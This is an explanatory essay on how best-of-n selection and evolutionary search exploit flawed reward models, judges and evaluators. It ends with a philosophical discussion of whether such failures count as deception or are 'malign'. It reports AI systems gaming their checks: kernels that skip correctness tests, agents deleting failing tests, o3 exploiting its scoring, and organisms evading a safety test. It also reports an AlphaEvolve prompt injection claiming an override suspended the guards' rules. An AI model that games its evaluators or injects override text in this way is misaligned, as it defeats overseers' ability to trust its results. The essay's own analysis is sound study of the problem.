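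A second experiment shows that even a small flaw can matter. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and used a proxy that scored nearly all of them exactly right. They reversed the relationship between score and quality only among the top-scoring answers, so that a higher score there meant a worse answer. Even when this affected just the top 5%, a gentler selection rule could beat plain best-of-n by 10% from about 50 drafts onward. With 50 drafts, the chance that at least one falls in the top 5% is 92%. Because the researchers added the flaw themselves, the experiment is evidence of what such a flaw does, not of how often real overseers have one.

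### Language models as judges

Instead of using a reward model, which returns a number, developers now often ask a general-purpose language model for a verdict. They might hope that a judge that can read an argument will be harder to fool. Taking the majority verdict of several judges also seems natural.

Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges and a public collection of answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with 100 answers to each question. The questions came from MATH-500 (mathematics) and GPQA (science). He picked a judge at random for each verdict and compared relying on a single verdict with taking the majority of up to nine. The system then submitted one of the accepted answers.

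On MATH-500, a single call accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the incorrect ones. A majority vote of nine calls accepted slightly more of both, and the extra calls changed the system's final accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. A majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters share, and the judges often made the same mistakes. Of about 11,000 incorrect answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

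On GPQA the extra calls helped, cutting the acceptance of incorrect answers by a quarter and raising final accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 drafts and 4.8 points with 64. A panel of judges can therefore raise the ceiling, but only where the judges' errors differ enough to cancel. According to Iyengar, a panel lowers the ceiling exactly when the majority vote increases the acceptance of incorrect answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

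He also tried submitting the answer with the highest score, which combined the outputs of many weaker scorers. On MATH-500, this answer was right 86–93% of the time for pools of 4 to 64, compared with about 81% for an answer that the judges had merely accepted. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, which is worse than a single judge call. The reliability of the top-scoring answer seems to depend on the subject as much as on the scorer.

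Judges also do better in ordinary tests than in selection. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research assistants were less accurate at finding the one sound piece of work among four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with a single flawed one. Some drop is unavoidable. If each flawed alternative had an independent 20% chance of outscoring the sound one, the sound one would win 80% of pairs but only 33% of contests against five. Best-of-n requires this kind of choice among many candidates, so a developer who knows only a judge's accuracy on pairs will expect too much of it. Language-model judges can also be led to reward empty answers.

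Some newer overseers, called generative verifiers, reason at length before they decide. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes how they can write out several lines of reasoning about an answer and combine them into one verdict. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) warns that once an AI system produces proofs on a large scale, a weak verifier ruins the whole run, because false lemmas pile up and later work relies on them.

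*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a verifier that splits a proof into pieces, proposes possible errors in each and checks every proposed error separately, with up to 30 repeated checks. Training cut the computation it needed to reject 58% of invalid proofs by a factor of almost four. If one proof in ten were valid, and the verifier accepted all the valid proofs along with the remaining 42% of invalid ones, only about 21% of the accepted proofs would be valid. The 58% rate was measured on a fixed set of proofs, not on the winners of a long search, which could well be harder to judge.

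### Does a stronger overseer remove the downturn?

Gao and colleagues' formula implies that a better reward model only postpones the downturn. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with the better reward models sometimes kept rising up to 8,192 drafts. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a simplified mathematical model, where error falls and then rises with more samples if the judge's standards are far enough from the true ones. So the downturn is not inevitable, at least over the ranges measured so far.

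The limited range can hide rare flaws, though. A fooling answer that the sampler writes once in a million drafts would win fewer than 1% of pools of 8,192, so it would barely affect a curve that stopped there. An experiment with a maximum n can show that an overseer has no flaw that the sampler hits often, but it cannot distinguish a flawless overseer from one whose flaws the sampler hits too rarely for the experiment to find. This may be enough in practice if the developer never draws more drafts than the experiment did and never changes the sampler.

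Iyengar compared answers by a larger and a smaller version of the same model under 19 reward models. With a fixed pass mark, the larger version's incorrect answers passed more often than the smaller one's under 16 of the reward models. The difference disappeared once he set a separate pass mark for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed. An overseer calibrated on one model may therefore be too lenient with another.

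### How much of this comes from the sampler?

In all of these experiments, a trained language model writes the candidates, and developers train many language models to win approval. If a model has already learned to sound convincing when it is wrong, best-of-n may just be picking out answers that reflect that tendency. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites some evidence for this concern from Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback made models more persuasive, so human evaluators accepted their incorrect answers more often.

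Two of the experiments partly rule out this explanation. Gao and colleagues' sampler was trained to imitate answers that people wrote, without any reinforcement learning on ratings. Khalaf and colleagues also used a model that had not yet gone through preference training. The rise and fall appeared in both experiments, so it does not require a sampler trained to please. Gao and colleagues also compared their usual sampler with one five times as large and found that quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The more capable sampler was apparently no better at exploiting the proxy, though they tried only two sizes. These samplers are still not neutral, because a model that imitates people may also pick up their habit of sounding sure of themselves.

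These experiments don't show how much of the damage comes from preference training and how much from drawing more drafts. Gao, Khalaf, Huang and their colleagues did not compare the same model before and after preference training under the same overseer. The curves alone cannot separate the two effects because, as long as fooling answers are rare, training that doubled their share of the sampler's drafts would do about as much damage as doubling the number of drafts. To tell the effects apart, a researcher would have to count fooling answers among single, unselected drafts before and after preference training.

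## What has evolutionary search done to its evaluators?

Best-of-n draws every pool of candidates from the same sampler, which is unchanged by earlier results. An evolutionary search keeps the best candidates from each round, makes altered copies of them and scores the copies, so whatever raised the score in one round is still there in the next. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution, which are replication, variation and competition. Best-of-n has variation and competition but no replication.

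Replication matters most when an exploit has several parts. Suppose the tenant's overseer gives a little undeserved credit for each of five features, such as a made-up citation or a made-up court case, and each has a 1% chance of appearing in a fresh draft, independently of the others. On average, one fresh draft in ten billion will have all five. Suppose instead that a search repeatedly alters the best draft so far, that each alteration has a 1% chance of adding any given missing feature, and that features already present stay. The search will then collect all five after about 230 alterations on average.

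The shortcut depends on the overseer rewarding each feature separately. If the score rose only when all five were present, selection could not favor candidates with only some of them, and the search would have to find the full set by chance. But when each added feature raises the score, the rarity of a complete exploit protects much less against evolutionary search than against best-of-n.

The component that writes the altered copies works from earlier winners and sometimes their scores, so it isn't a sampler in the sense used so far, and "proposer" is a better name for it.

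### Loopholes in ordinary tests

GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by evolving it. Its proposer makes blind changes to the code, and its evaluator counts how many tests each version passes. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts from people who run such searches. In one, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as being in order.

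In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After one program deleted those files, the evaluator gave every program in the population a perfect score, although the researchers read the programs and found them plainly broken. A third evaluator limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

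The researchers eventually fixed these evaluators, but a repair can open another loophole. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they were long poles with heavy heads, and that they toppled over and swung their feet into the air. In a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, physicists patched their energy model after the winning arrangement put every atom at the same point. The next winning arrangement broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

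### Ofria's organisms

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, built an evaluator to try to stop digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, from evolving to replicate faster. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to exclude this effect because he was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and let the others stay in the population.

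Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms appeared not to replicate in the test, but they replicated faster than their ancestors in the normal environment.

This could have evolved in steps, starting with a mutation that made an organism halt on the test's inputs. The mutant would pass because it was no faster than its parent, and it would lose little in the normal environment if those inputs were rare there. Any descendant that gained a mutation for speed would also pass, because it too would halt in the test. These gains could then add up over many generations without the test detecting any of them.

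Ofria next made the test harder to recognise by drawing its inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Although the organisms could no longer tell the two environments apart, they now performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, at random. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. The system tested organisms only when a mutation occurred, so once a mutant passed, its unmutated copies could benefit without another test.

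The fix that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. AI safety writers often retell the story and tend to distort this detail. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, an online essay that took the story from a blogger's paraphrase, says that Ofria's solution was "to just monitor" the organisms and eliminate those that sped up. It compares this to watching an AI system and shutting it down when something dangerous starts to happen. A commenter pointed out that Ofria had changed the environment to remove faster replicators automatically, rather than monitoring the organisms himself, which left them without a more permissive environment to return to after the test. Lehman and colleagues' account fits the commenter's reading.

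The essay is right that no organism worked out how to deceive Ofria. Random mutation produced the candidates, and a program tested them by measuring their speed. Selection favoured mutants that exploited the test's fixed inputs and, later, mutants that exploited being tested only once. Ofria noticed because he was also watching the population's replication rate, which the test should have kept flat. An organism could respond to certain inputs, but it had no model of Ofria or of what his test was for. This does not settle whether its behaviour counts as deception.

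### Fast kernels that skipped the check

Intent is easy to rule out when random mutation produces the variants. Many recent searches use language models to write them instead, because a model's edits are far more likely to be useful than random ones. The models' training data also includes a great deal of text about tests and how to pass them.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how four language models proposed kernels. The evaluator checked each new kernel's output against the output of PyTorch, a standard software library, and timed the kernel. The models' prompts included up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest,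 and could also include measurements of how those kernels ran.

The system matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. The reported speed-up was 50 times or more on a few operations, and the company cited speed-ups of 10 to 100 times in its announcement, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025).

Then a Twitter user, main_horse, examined some kernels and helped identify a flaw in the evaluation code. The system had found what the company called a memory exploit, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI acknowledged this and strengthened the evaluator. Its revised report says the exploit worked in "a small percentage of cases", while *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the public statement as saying "a number of cases". Lange and colleagues also mention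 checking the top kernels themselves for accuracy and exploitative code, but an outsider exposed the problem.

The tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a simple exploit of this general kind, in which the kernel does nothing. If the evaluator reads the answer from memory that still holds a correct result from an earlier calculation, the empty kernel passes, and no kernel that does the work can be faster.

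A search for speed will therefore rank such a kernel first, as best-of-n would. The evolutionary loop also puts it into later prompts as the fastest example so far, and a language model can copy the trick from the prompt without identifying why the kernel is fast. Sakana AI's system kept an archive of successful kernels and showed them to the models during related tasks, so a trick could in principle spread from one task to another.

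In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues returned to the problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times, so the gain over PyTorch shrank by more than three-quarters. Some kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

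Not all of that drop reflects cheating. Some of the flawed tasks compared new kernels with needlessly slow PyTorch code, which inflated the speedup even for kernels that did the calculation. A kernel could pass other tasks without doing the calculation, because their outputs either barely changed from one random input to the next or were so small that rounding errors could exceed them.

The new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel from several starting states and with different input settings, and measures running time in more than one way. The system also now uses three language-model verifiers to screen proposals for errors before they run on the hardware. The verifiers were right 73% to 82% of the time on balanced sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would be right half the time. On the new benchmark, the system's kernels still ran faster than PyTorch's, by up to 2.5 times on the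 forward pass (the calculation that produces a network's output). So the search had also been finding real improvements, but none close to a hundredfold.

The same paper compares best-of-n with a loop in which the model sees a summary of its errors and tries again. For the same amount of computation, the loop produced correct kernels more reliably. The loop relied on feedback rather than on generating new candidates from the best earlier ones, but it shows how much a proposer can gain from information about the evaluator's verdicts, which could also help it find exploits.

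Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels was still causing extra work in 2026. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses it as a baseline for 59 problems. For each problem, the kernels marked correct were reviewed from fastest to slowest for gaming or merely calling PyTorch, until one passed or none were left. This is a sensible way to clean an archive, but it also selects for kernels that can get past the reviewer. The danger is smaller than in the original search, because these kernels were not evolved against that reviewer.

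The same pattern of exploit and repair occurs well beyond kernels. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes AI agents that delete failing tests or alter the verifier while it runs. Developers usually remove the offending submission and patch that one verifier, but the same kinds of exploit recur in other tasks.

### AlphaEvolve and the leaky verifier

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the same method to mathematics. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). A language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator, a fixed piece of code usually written by the user, runs each new program and scores the result. In the standard set-up, each program is itself a search procedure, with perhaps 100 seconds to find the best mathematical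 object it can. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates, and ordinary numerical code does much of the optimisation against the evaluator.

The system matched the best known results on most problems and improved on several. Georgiev and colleagues also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was a verifier that checked a condition only at selected points. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the verifier checks only a thousand points, a function that dips below zero only between those points will pass.

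A clear example appeared on the first problem tried, which asks how large a function's overlap with shifted copies of itself can stay across a whole range of shifts. The language model suggested functions directly, and sooner or later it always produced a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration in the scoring code and received an impossibly high score. A computer usually estimates an integral from a function's values at a limited number of points, so a function with spikes in the right places can seem to have far more overlap than it has. This exploit is easy to recognise because mathematicians had already proved that the quantity cannot exceed 0.411.

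Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would use the standard set-up and allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size, as they did successfully on similar problems. The overlap of such a function can be calculated exactly from the heights of its steps, which leaves no estimate to exploit. For other problems, they made the evaluator stricter. In one about points in the plane, it gave a score of minus infinity if two points were too close together or three were nearly in line, because rounding errors could corrupt the result. For a three-dimensional version of the problem of moving a sofa round a corner, they wrote code that counted only the volume that provably fitted. It gave a volume of 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84.

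A search can also adapt to an evaluator whose scores are all accurate but cover only some cases. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way to tile square grids of any size with as few rectangles as possible, but scored its programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 25 or 36. It found programs that were optimal for those grids but unreliable for others.

### When the proposer writes down its plan

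An exploit like the irregular function is, on its own, weak evidence that the language model was trying to fool the scoring code, because random mutation has produced a very similar one. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures, using random mutation to propose new designs. His simulator also used a simple method of numerical integration, whose errors grew when things moved fast, and some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts and gain free energy from those errors.

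In two side experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve's programs query other language models. One was a game in which a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. For a small fee, it could question an "oracle", a cheap model that knew the function and had instructions not to reveal it. The search found phrasings that sometimes made the oracle repeat the function, and the best programs then specialised in extracting it quickly. The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted anything else as "yes". That stopped the leak, but the oracle's answers were still often wrong.

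The other was a logic puzzle with three doors and three guards: an angel who tells the truth, a devil who lies, and a gatekeeper who is truthful only about one door. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions. Cheap language models played the guards, and the evaluator averaged a program's winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would win $110 every time against guards who followed the rules, but it averaged only $83 because its convoluted question confused the models playing the guards. The search then produced a series of rewordings.

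| What the question did | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Asked whether the guard would say "yes" if asked about the $110 door | $83 |
| Put the same question in a different order | $93 |
| Told the guard to listen carefully and spelled the question out | $94 |
| Presented itself as an objective fact-check | $96 |
| Asked the guard to answer as if it were the angel | $98 |
| Claimed a system error and told the guard to act as the angel | $103 |
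| Claimed that an override had suspended the guard's personality and rules | $110 |

The last question is a fooling answer. It scored $27 more than the correct solution, but it would fail against a real devil, who would lie about the prize and ignore the override. The winnings rose in small steps, as they would if the search only kept whichever rewording scored best.

But here AlphaEvolve also wrote notes explaining its proposal, in which it identified the guards' handling of the question as the bottleneck. It then proposed a prompt injection, which is text designed to override a model's instructions, and wrote that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". It noted that the guards were language models told to play a role, and that a well-crafted prompt could confuse them. Unlike Ofria's organisms, a component of this search represented part of the evaluator, identified a weakness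 in it and chose a false statement to exploit it.

That comes close to intent in the full sense. A language model's stated reasons do not always match what produced its output, and this was a single, rather artificial puzzle. Still, it would be hard to argue that nothing in the system aimed to make the guards believe something false.

The bogus kernels are harder to judge, because the code can look the same whether a kernel that never writes its output is a deliberate trick or an ordinary programming mistake. When Sakana AI's researchers write that the system "found a way to 'cheat'", they describe the result, not the motive. The Stanford lab also lists cases in which a model writes a real kernel but never calls it, and relies on a simpler version instead. This looks more like concealment, but a programmer who forgot to remove a fallback could leave the same code.

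A language model can also exploit an evaluator without an evolutionary loop. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* cites a finding by Sydney Von Arx that o3, an OpenAI model, exploited its scoring in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. A search that used such a model to propose candidates would have exploits to choose from in its first round, and selection would only have to keep them. Ofria's organisms started without an exploit, so mutation and selection had to build one.

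## Can a search deceive, and is the failure malign?

Ofria's organisms stopped replicating when they received the test's inputs, so they passed a test that should have removed them. A biologist who studies mimicry would probably call that deception, but many philosophers who write about lying would not, because the organisms had no intentions. "Malign" is similarly ambiguous, since it may describe an optimiser's aim or only the result of the optimisation.

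Three cases show where theories of deception disagree. The first is a lucky error, in which the tenant receives a single unscored draft with the false claim about clause 14(b) and happens to believe it. The second is the same letter, but selected as the highest-scoring of 100 drafts. The third is Ofria's organism.

### Deception as an intentional act

Dictionaries define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* why this is too broad. By that definition, a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light, and a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning David Lewis, deceives a listener who thinks of C. S. Lewis. Under the traditional definition, therefore, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or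 believes to be false. Many philosophers who insist on intent use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without it.

None of the three cases is deception under the traditional definition. The letter did mislead the tenant, and the organism misled the test if a program that measures speed can have beliefs. But the definition does not distinguish a fluke from a trait that selection refined over many generations.

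Other philosophers have adjusted the definition, and two of their changes affect cases like the tenant's. Thomas Carson's version requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true; he need not believe it is false. Suppose a man has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces a woman that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. On Carson's version, he has deceived her. This fits language models rather well, because a model might write to convince a reader without representing whether clause 14(b) says what the letter claims. Such a model could deceive without knowing the truth, though it would still need to aim to convince someone.

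Mahon proposes that a deceiver must also produce the evidence the victim relies on. This rules out planting a belief by brain surgery. It also means that a man who writes a book to convince his friend that there are vampires in England deceives him, while a man who gets his friend to read somebody else's book does not. The requirement is awkward for search, because a person who looks through a hundred drafts for the one that will fool the overseer has written none of them, yet submitting that draft would be fraud. One could reply that submitting the draft produces new evidence, but then handing over somebody else's book would too.

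At the other extreme, Chisholm and Feehan argued in 1977 that deception can be unintentional. Their broadest definition includes anyone who causes or allows another person to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss a true one. By that definition, the lucky error is deceptive, and so are many ordinary cases of staying silent. A definition without intent therefore needs some other way to tell deception from error.

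### Fireflies, payoffs and misinformation

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the flashes that females of another genus, *Photinus*, use to attract mates, and then eat the males that respond. A firefly very probably doesn't intend anyone to believe anything. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) argue in *Deception* that a good theory should cover both fireflies and human liars, and still separate deception from error.

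Biologists usually separate the two by costs and benefits. Artiga and Paternotte set out an influential version by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which starts from how much a signal m changes the probability of a state of the world q:

I(m, q) = log₂ (P(q | m) / P(q))

A signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that does not hold or lowers the probability of one that does. In the earlier example, 30% of drafts are correct and 0.1% are fooling. If all the correct and fooling drafts contain an exact citation and the visibly wrong drafts do not, seeing a citation raises the probability that a draft is correct from 30% to 99.7%, which is 1.73 bits of information. If the draft is a fooling one, those 1.73 bits are misinformation.

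If misinformation were enough for deception, every honest mistake would be deceptive. Skyrms therefore also requires that signals of this type systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver, compared with what would happen if the receiver knew the true state and acted in its own best interest.

The lucky error fails these conditions because it isn't systematic. The organism meets the first condition because passing the test keeps it in the population, but it is less clear whether it meets the second. A test program can't be harmed, so any harm must be to Ofria, whose experiment the organism spoils.

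Best-of-n has no obvious sender. The sampler gains nothing when one of its drafts wins, and a letter does not benefit from delivery as a firefly benefits from a meal. If the developer trained the sampler on winning letters, a successful trick would become more common in later drafts. The sampler would then have something like a payoff, even if the first winning letter were word for word the same as it would have been without the training.

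Artiga and Paternotte deny that deception must benefit the deceiver or harm the deceived. People tell white lies that help the listener, and some lies hurt the liar. After a rival injured his hand, a chimpanzee called Yeroen limped only when that rival was around. Observers can recognise this as a trick without knowing whether it harmed the rival. Artiga and Paternotte also object that a stick insect deceives predators without sending a signal in the usual biological sense. Their evidence is weakest for non-human deception that harms the deceiver or helps the deceived, since they found no real examples and had to invent some.

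### What selection was for

Artiga and Paternotte define deception in terms of functions instead of payoffs. They take a trait's function to be the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A state is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation, or of keeping information from someone, and succeeds. Functions can come from natural selection or, in human speech, from a speaker's intention, so the definition also covers deliberate lies.

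The organisms' pause meets this criterion. The trait persisted because pausing during the test made their replication rate elsewhere seem lower than it was. The lucky error does not meet it, and neither does a capuchin monkey's alarm call when the monkey wrongly thinks a predator is near. Alarm calls exist because they are usually informative.

The best-of-n winner is harder to classify. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse an existing signal. They call this a "collective error" because the signal's misleading effect had nothing to do with how the mutation spread. The claim about clause 14(b) also arose by chance, but it reached the tenant because of its effect on the overseer, whereas the mutation spread for other reasons. For deception, however, they require selection over a long enough time, and the letter has gone through only one round.

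A looser theory of function might cover the letter. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, argues that a trait can acquire a function by helping its bearer persist, even if the bearer never reproduces. Critics worry that this theory assigns functions to too many things. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* mentions the standard example of rocks on a beach, where some wear away faster than others. Hardness helps a rock last, but few people would say that this is the function of hardness.

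In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) limits the theory to populations whose members affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Drafts in best-of-n meet this condition because only one can win, so every strong draft lowers the chances of the rest. If the overseer accepted every draft above a pass mark, the drafts would survive or fail independently, much as rocks do. It would be strange if the same false clause were deceptive in best-of-n but a mere error when drafts only had to reach a pass mark.

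Historical theories also have a problem of timing, because an effect has to occur before it can give anything a function. When the overseer scores the letter, the false citation has no record of success, and by the time it has one, it has already fooled the overseer. Sakana AI's search is different because it gave fast kernels back to the language models as examples. The first kernel that avoided the correctness check may have been an accident, but a copy made from it would exist partly because the trick had worked. A functional theorist could therefore call the first kernel an error and the copy deceptive, even if their code were identical.

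*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) develops the theory further. A trait deceptively mimics a model (the thing it resembles) if its function is to put the receiver in the same representational state as the model would, but with false content, by partly copying the model. For example, a stick insect makes a predator represent a branch. If we count a measurement as a representation, Ofria's organism made the test register an organism that replicates slowly.

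Some exploits work without mimicking anything. The GenProg program that deleted the files of correct answers left the evaluator with nothing to compare it against, but it did not look like a working program. Neither the mimicry definition nor Mahon's requirement about evidence seems to cover this case. That exclusion is reasonable because disabling an evaluator differs from fooling it, although the score may be the same.

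Natural deception also has a limit that is missing in the tenant's case. Artiga and Paternotte cite the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that selection works against deception once it becomes too common. If most flashing fireflies were predators, males that ignored the flashes would do better. The tenant's overseer does not evolve or learn, so it keeps giving full marks to letters that fool it, however often they win.

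Philosophers now apply the functional approach to people as well as animals. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) argues that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, whether or not the person intended to deceive anyone. The preface of *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) credits Artiga and Paternotte's earlier paper with helping to persuade its author to stop treating deception as a kind of manipulation. The intentional account remains common, but a philosopher can now deny that deception requires intent and still distinguish deception from error.

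### A definition made for risk

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, avoids most of these questions by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. An AI system can meet this definition without literal beliefs or goals, as long as its behaviour regularly tends to create false beliefs and results from optimising for something other than truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. The survey's examples include Ofria's organisms, under the heading of cheating a safety test.

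A lucky error does not count as deception, and the survey excludes chatbots' confabulations, which are false statements produced without manipulation. Best-of-n probably does count once the pool is large. With 1,000 drafts, the system in the worked example usually fools the overseer, because it optimises for the score. With 16 drafts it seldom does, and it is less clear whether that is a regular pattern. The answer also depends on what counts as the system, since the sampler alone only confabulates, while the sampler, overseer and selection rule together meet the definition of deception.

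This is a sensible definition for a regulator, who has to act on what a system does to people before anyone settles whether it has beliefs. But under this definition, it is hard to count all the survey's own examples as deception and still exclude confabulations. The survey counts imitation as deception, including when language models repeat common myths, such as that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. A model trained to predict text optimises for something other than truth, and its false claims follow a pattern, but the same could be said of a model that regularly invents clauses.

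### Three ways to read "malign"

Christiano defined malign as "actively optimizing for something bad" but did not specify what has to do the optimising. It could be a component with an aim, the system as a whole, or the step that picked the answer. Each of these three readings has some merit.

On the *intent reading*, a failure is malign only if some component aims at the bad result. The component need not regard the result as bad, and a schemer (a model that deliberately deceives its overseer to pursue its own goal) may regard it as good. The best argument for this reading is that it gives safety researchers something definite to look for. It also fits Christiano's expectation that inspecting a trained model would reveal malign failures more easily than benign ones.

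Ofria's organisms are the best objection. No component aimed at anything, but every change that spread by getting past the test favoured faster replication, which is what Ofria was trying to prevent. Christiano thought benign failures were tolerable partly because they do not systematically push against what people want. If the organisms' evasion is benign, then some benign failures do.

On the *process reading*, a failure is malign if the whole system optimises for approval in cases where higher approval doesn't mean higher quality. If one model privately drafted a hundred letters, predicted the overseer's score for each and submitted the one with the highest prediction, most people would say it was optimising for approval. Best-of-n carries out the same steps in separate programs, and the tenant gets the same letter. It seems arbitrary to call the failure benign just because an engineer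 split the steps between programs.

Taken literally, the process reading makes every imperfect optimiser malign, including most teachers and every hiring committee, because approval and quality always differ in some cases. In the worked example, choosing the best of 16 drafts makes a correct letter far more likely, and it would be unreasonable to call that process malign just because the overseer has a rare flaw.

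A defender could limit the reading to systems that select past the point where more selection makes the answer worse. In the worked example, that would make the process benign with 16 drafts and malign with 17. The best number of drafts also depends on how bad a wrong answer is, as Stroebl and colleagues found when they counted the harm of faulty programs. The harm to a tenant could depend on the rent, so the rent could determine whether the process is malign. That is not what anybody meant by malign, though a developer might find the threshold useful.

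On the *selection reading*, a failure is malign if the answer won because it fools the overseer. The main advantage of this reading is that it applies to individual failures instead of whole systems. With 16 drafts, the tenant gets a visibly wrong letter about 0.3% of the time, because all 16 drafts were visibly wrong and one of them had to win. That failure would be malign on the process reading, at least in its unrestricted form, but not on the selection reading. Developers can also use the selection reading to estimate how much harm selection does. If 1,000 tenants each receive a single unscored draft, one on average gets a letter that would fool the overseer. If they each receive the highest-scoring of 100 drafts, about 95 do, so selection accounts for about 94 of those 95.

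### Did the letter win because it was false?

The selection reading depends heavily on the word "because". The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the difficulty with a toy, which *From Toys to Games* describes as a stack of platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. The toy contains balls of different sizes and colours, and when a child shakes it, the smallest balls reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy has selected green balls, but it has selected them because they are small.

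The letter about clause 14(b) may be like a green ball, selected for a trait other than its falsehood. In the original version of the story, the overseer rewards exact citations and never looks them up, so a letter that cited the real notice clause just as exactly would have scored just as well. The search selected for exactness, and the letter it found happened to be false. In the worked example, by contrast, drafts that fool the overseer outscore correct ones, so the falsehood itself can help the letter win.

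A developer can test for this by correcting the error and nothing else, then rescoring the answer. If the score falls, selection favoured the error. AlphaEvolve's irregular function, for example, would lose its impossible score without its spikes. If the score stays the same, the overseer only failed to detect the error. The tenant may not care about the difference, so a defender of the selection reading could require only the weaker condition that the answer won because of some feature the overseer overrates.

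Sober also argued that natural selection cannot explain why an individual organism has the traits it has rather than different ones. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, defends this claim against Bence Nanay and argues that Nanay's criticism does not address it. The claim fits best-of-n well. Selection explains why the tenant received this letter and not another, but the sampler's confusion explains why the letter gets clause 14(b) wrong. Someone who wants to call the failure benign could say that the error itself was innocent and that the only fault lay in selecting the letter that contained it.

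That defence is weaker for an evolutionary search, where earlier selection determines which candidates later ones are copied from. Even if Sober is right about each individual, selection still explains why such a search ever produces a candidate with all the parts of a complicated exploit.

### Where the readings disagree

The table applies the readings to four failures. The random error is a single draft that reached the tenant without any scoring.

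| Failure | Intent reading | Process reading | Selection reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| Best-of-n winner that fools the overseer | Benign | Malign | Malign |
| Evolved evasion of a test | Benign | Malign | Malign |
| Schemer's deception of its overseer | Malign | Malign | Malign |

Everybody agrees that the random error is benign because it has none of the disputed features. No component had a bad aim, and no process rewarded approval. The schemer has all of these features. It aims to make the overseer believe something false, it pursues approval where approval and quality differ, and its answer passes because it fools the overseer. Writers who considered only these two cases could use "malign" without working out which feature they meant.

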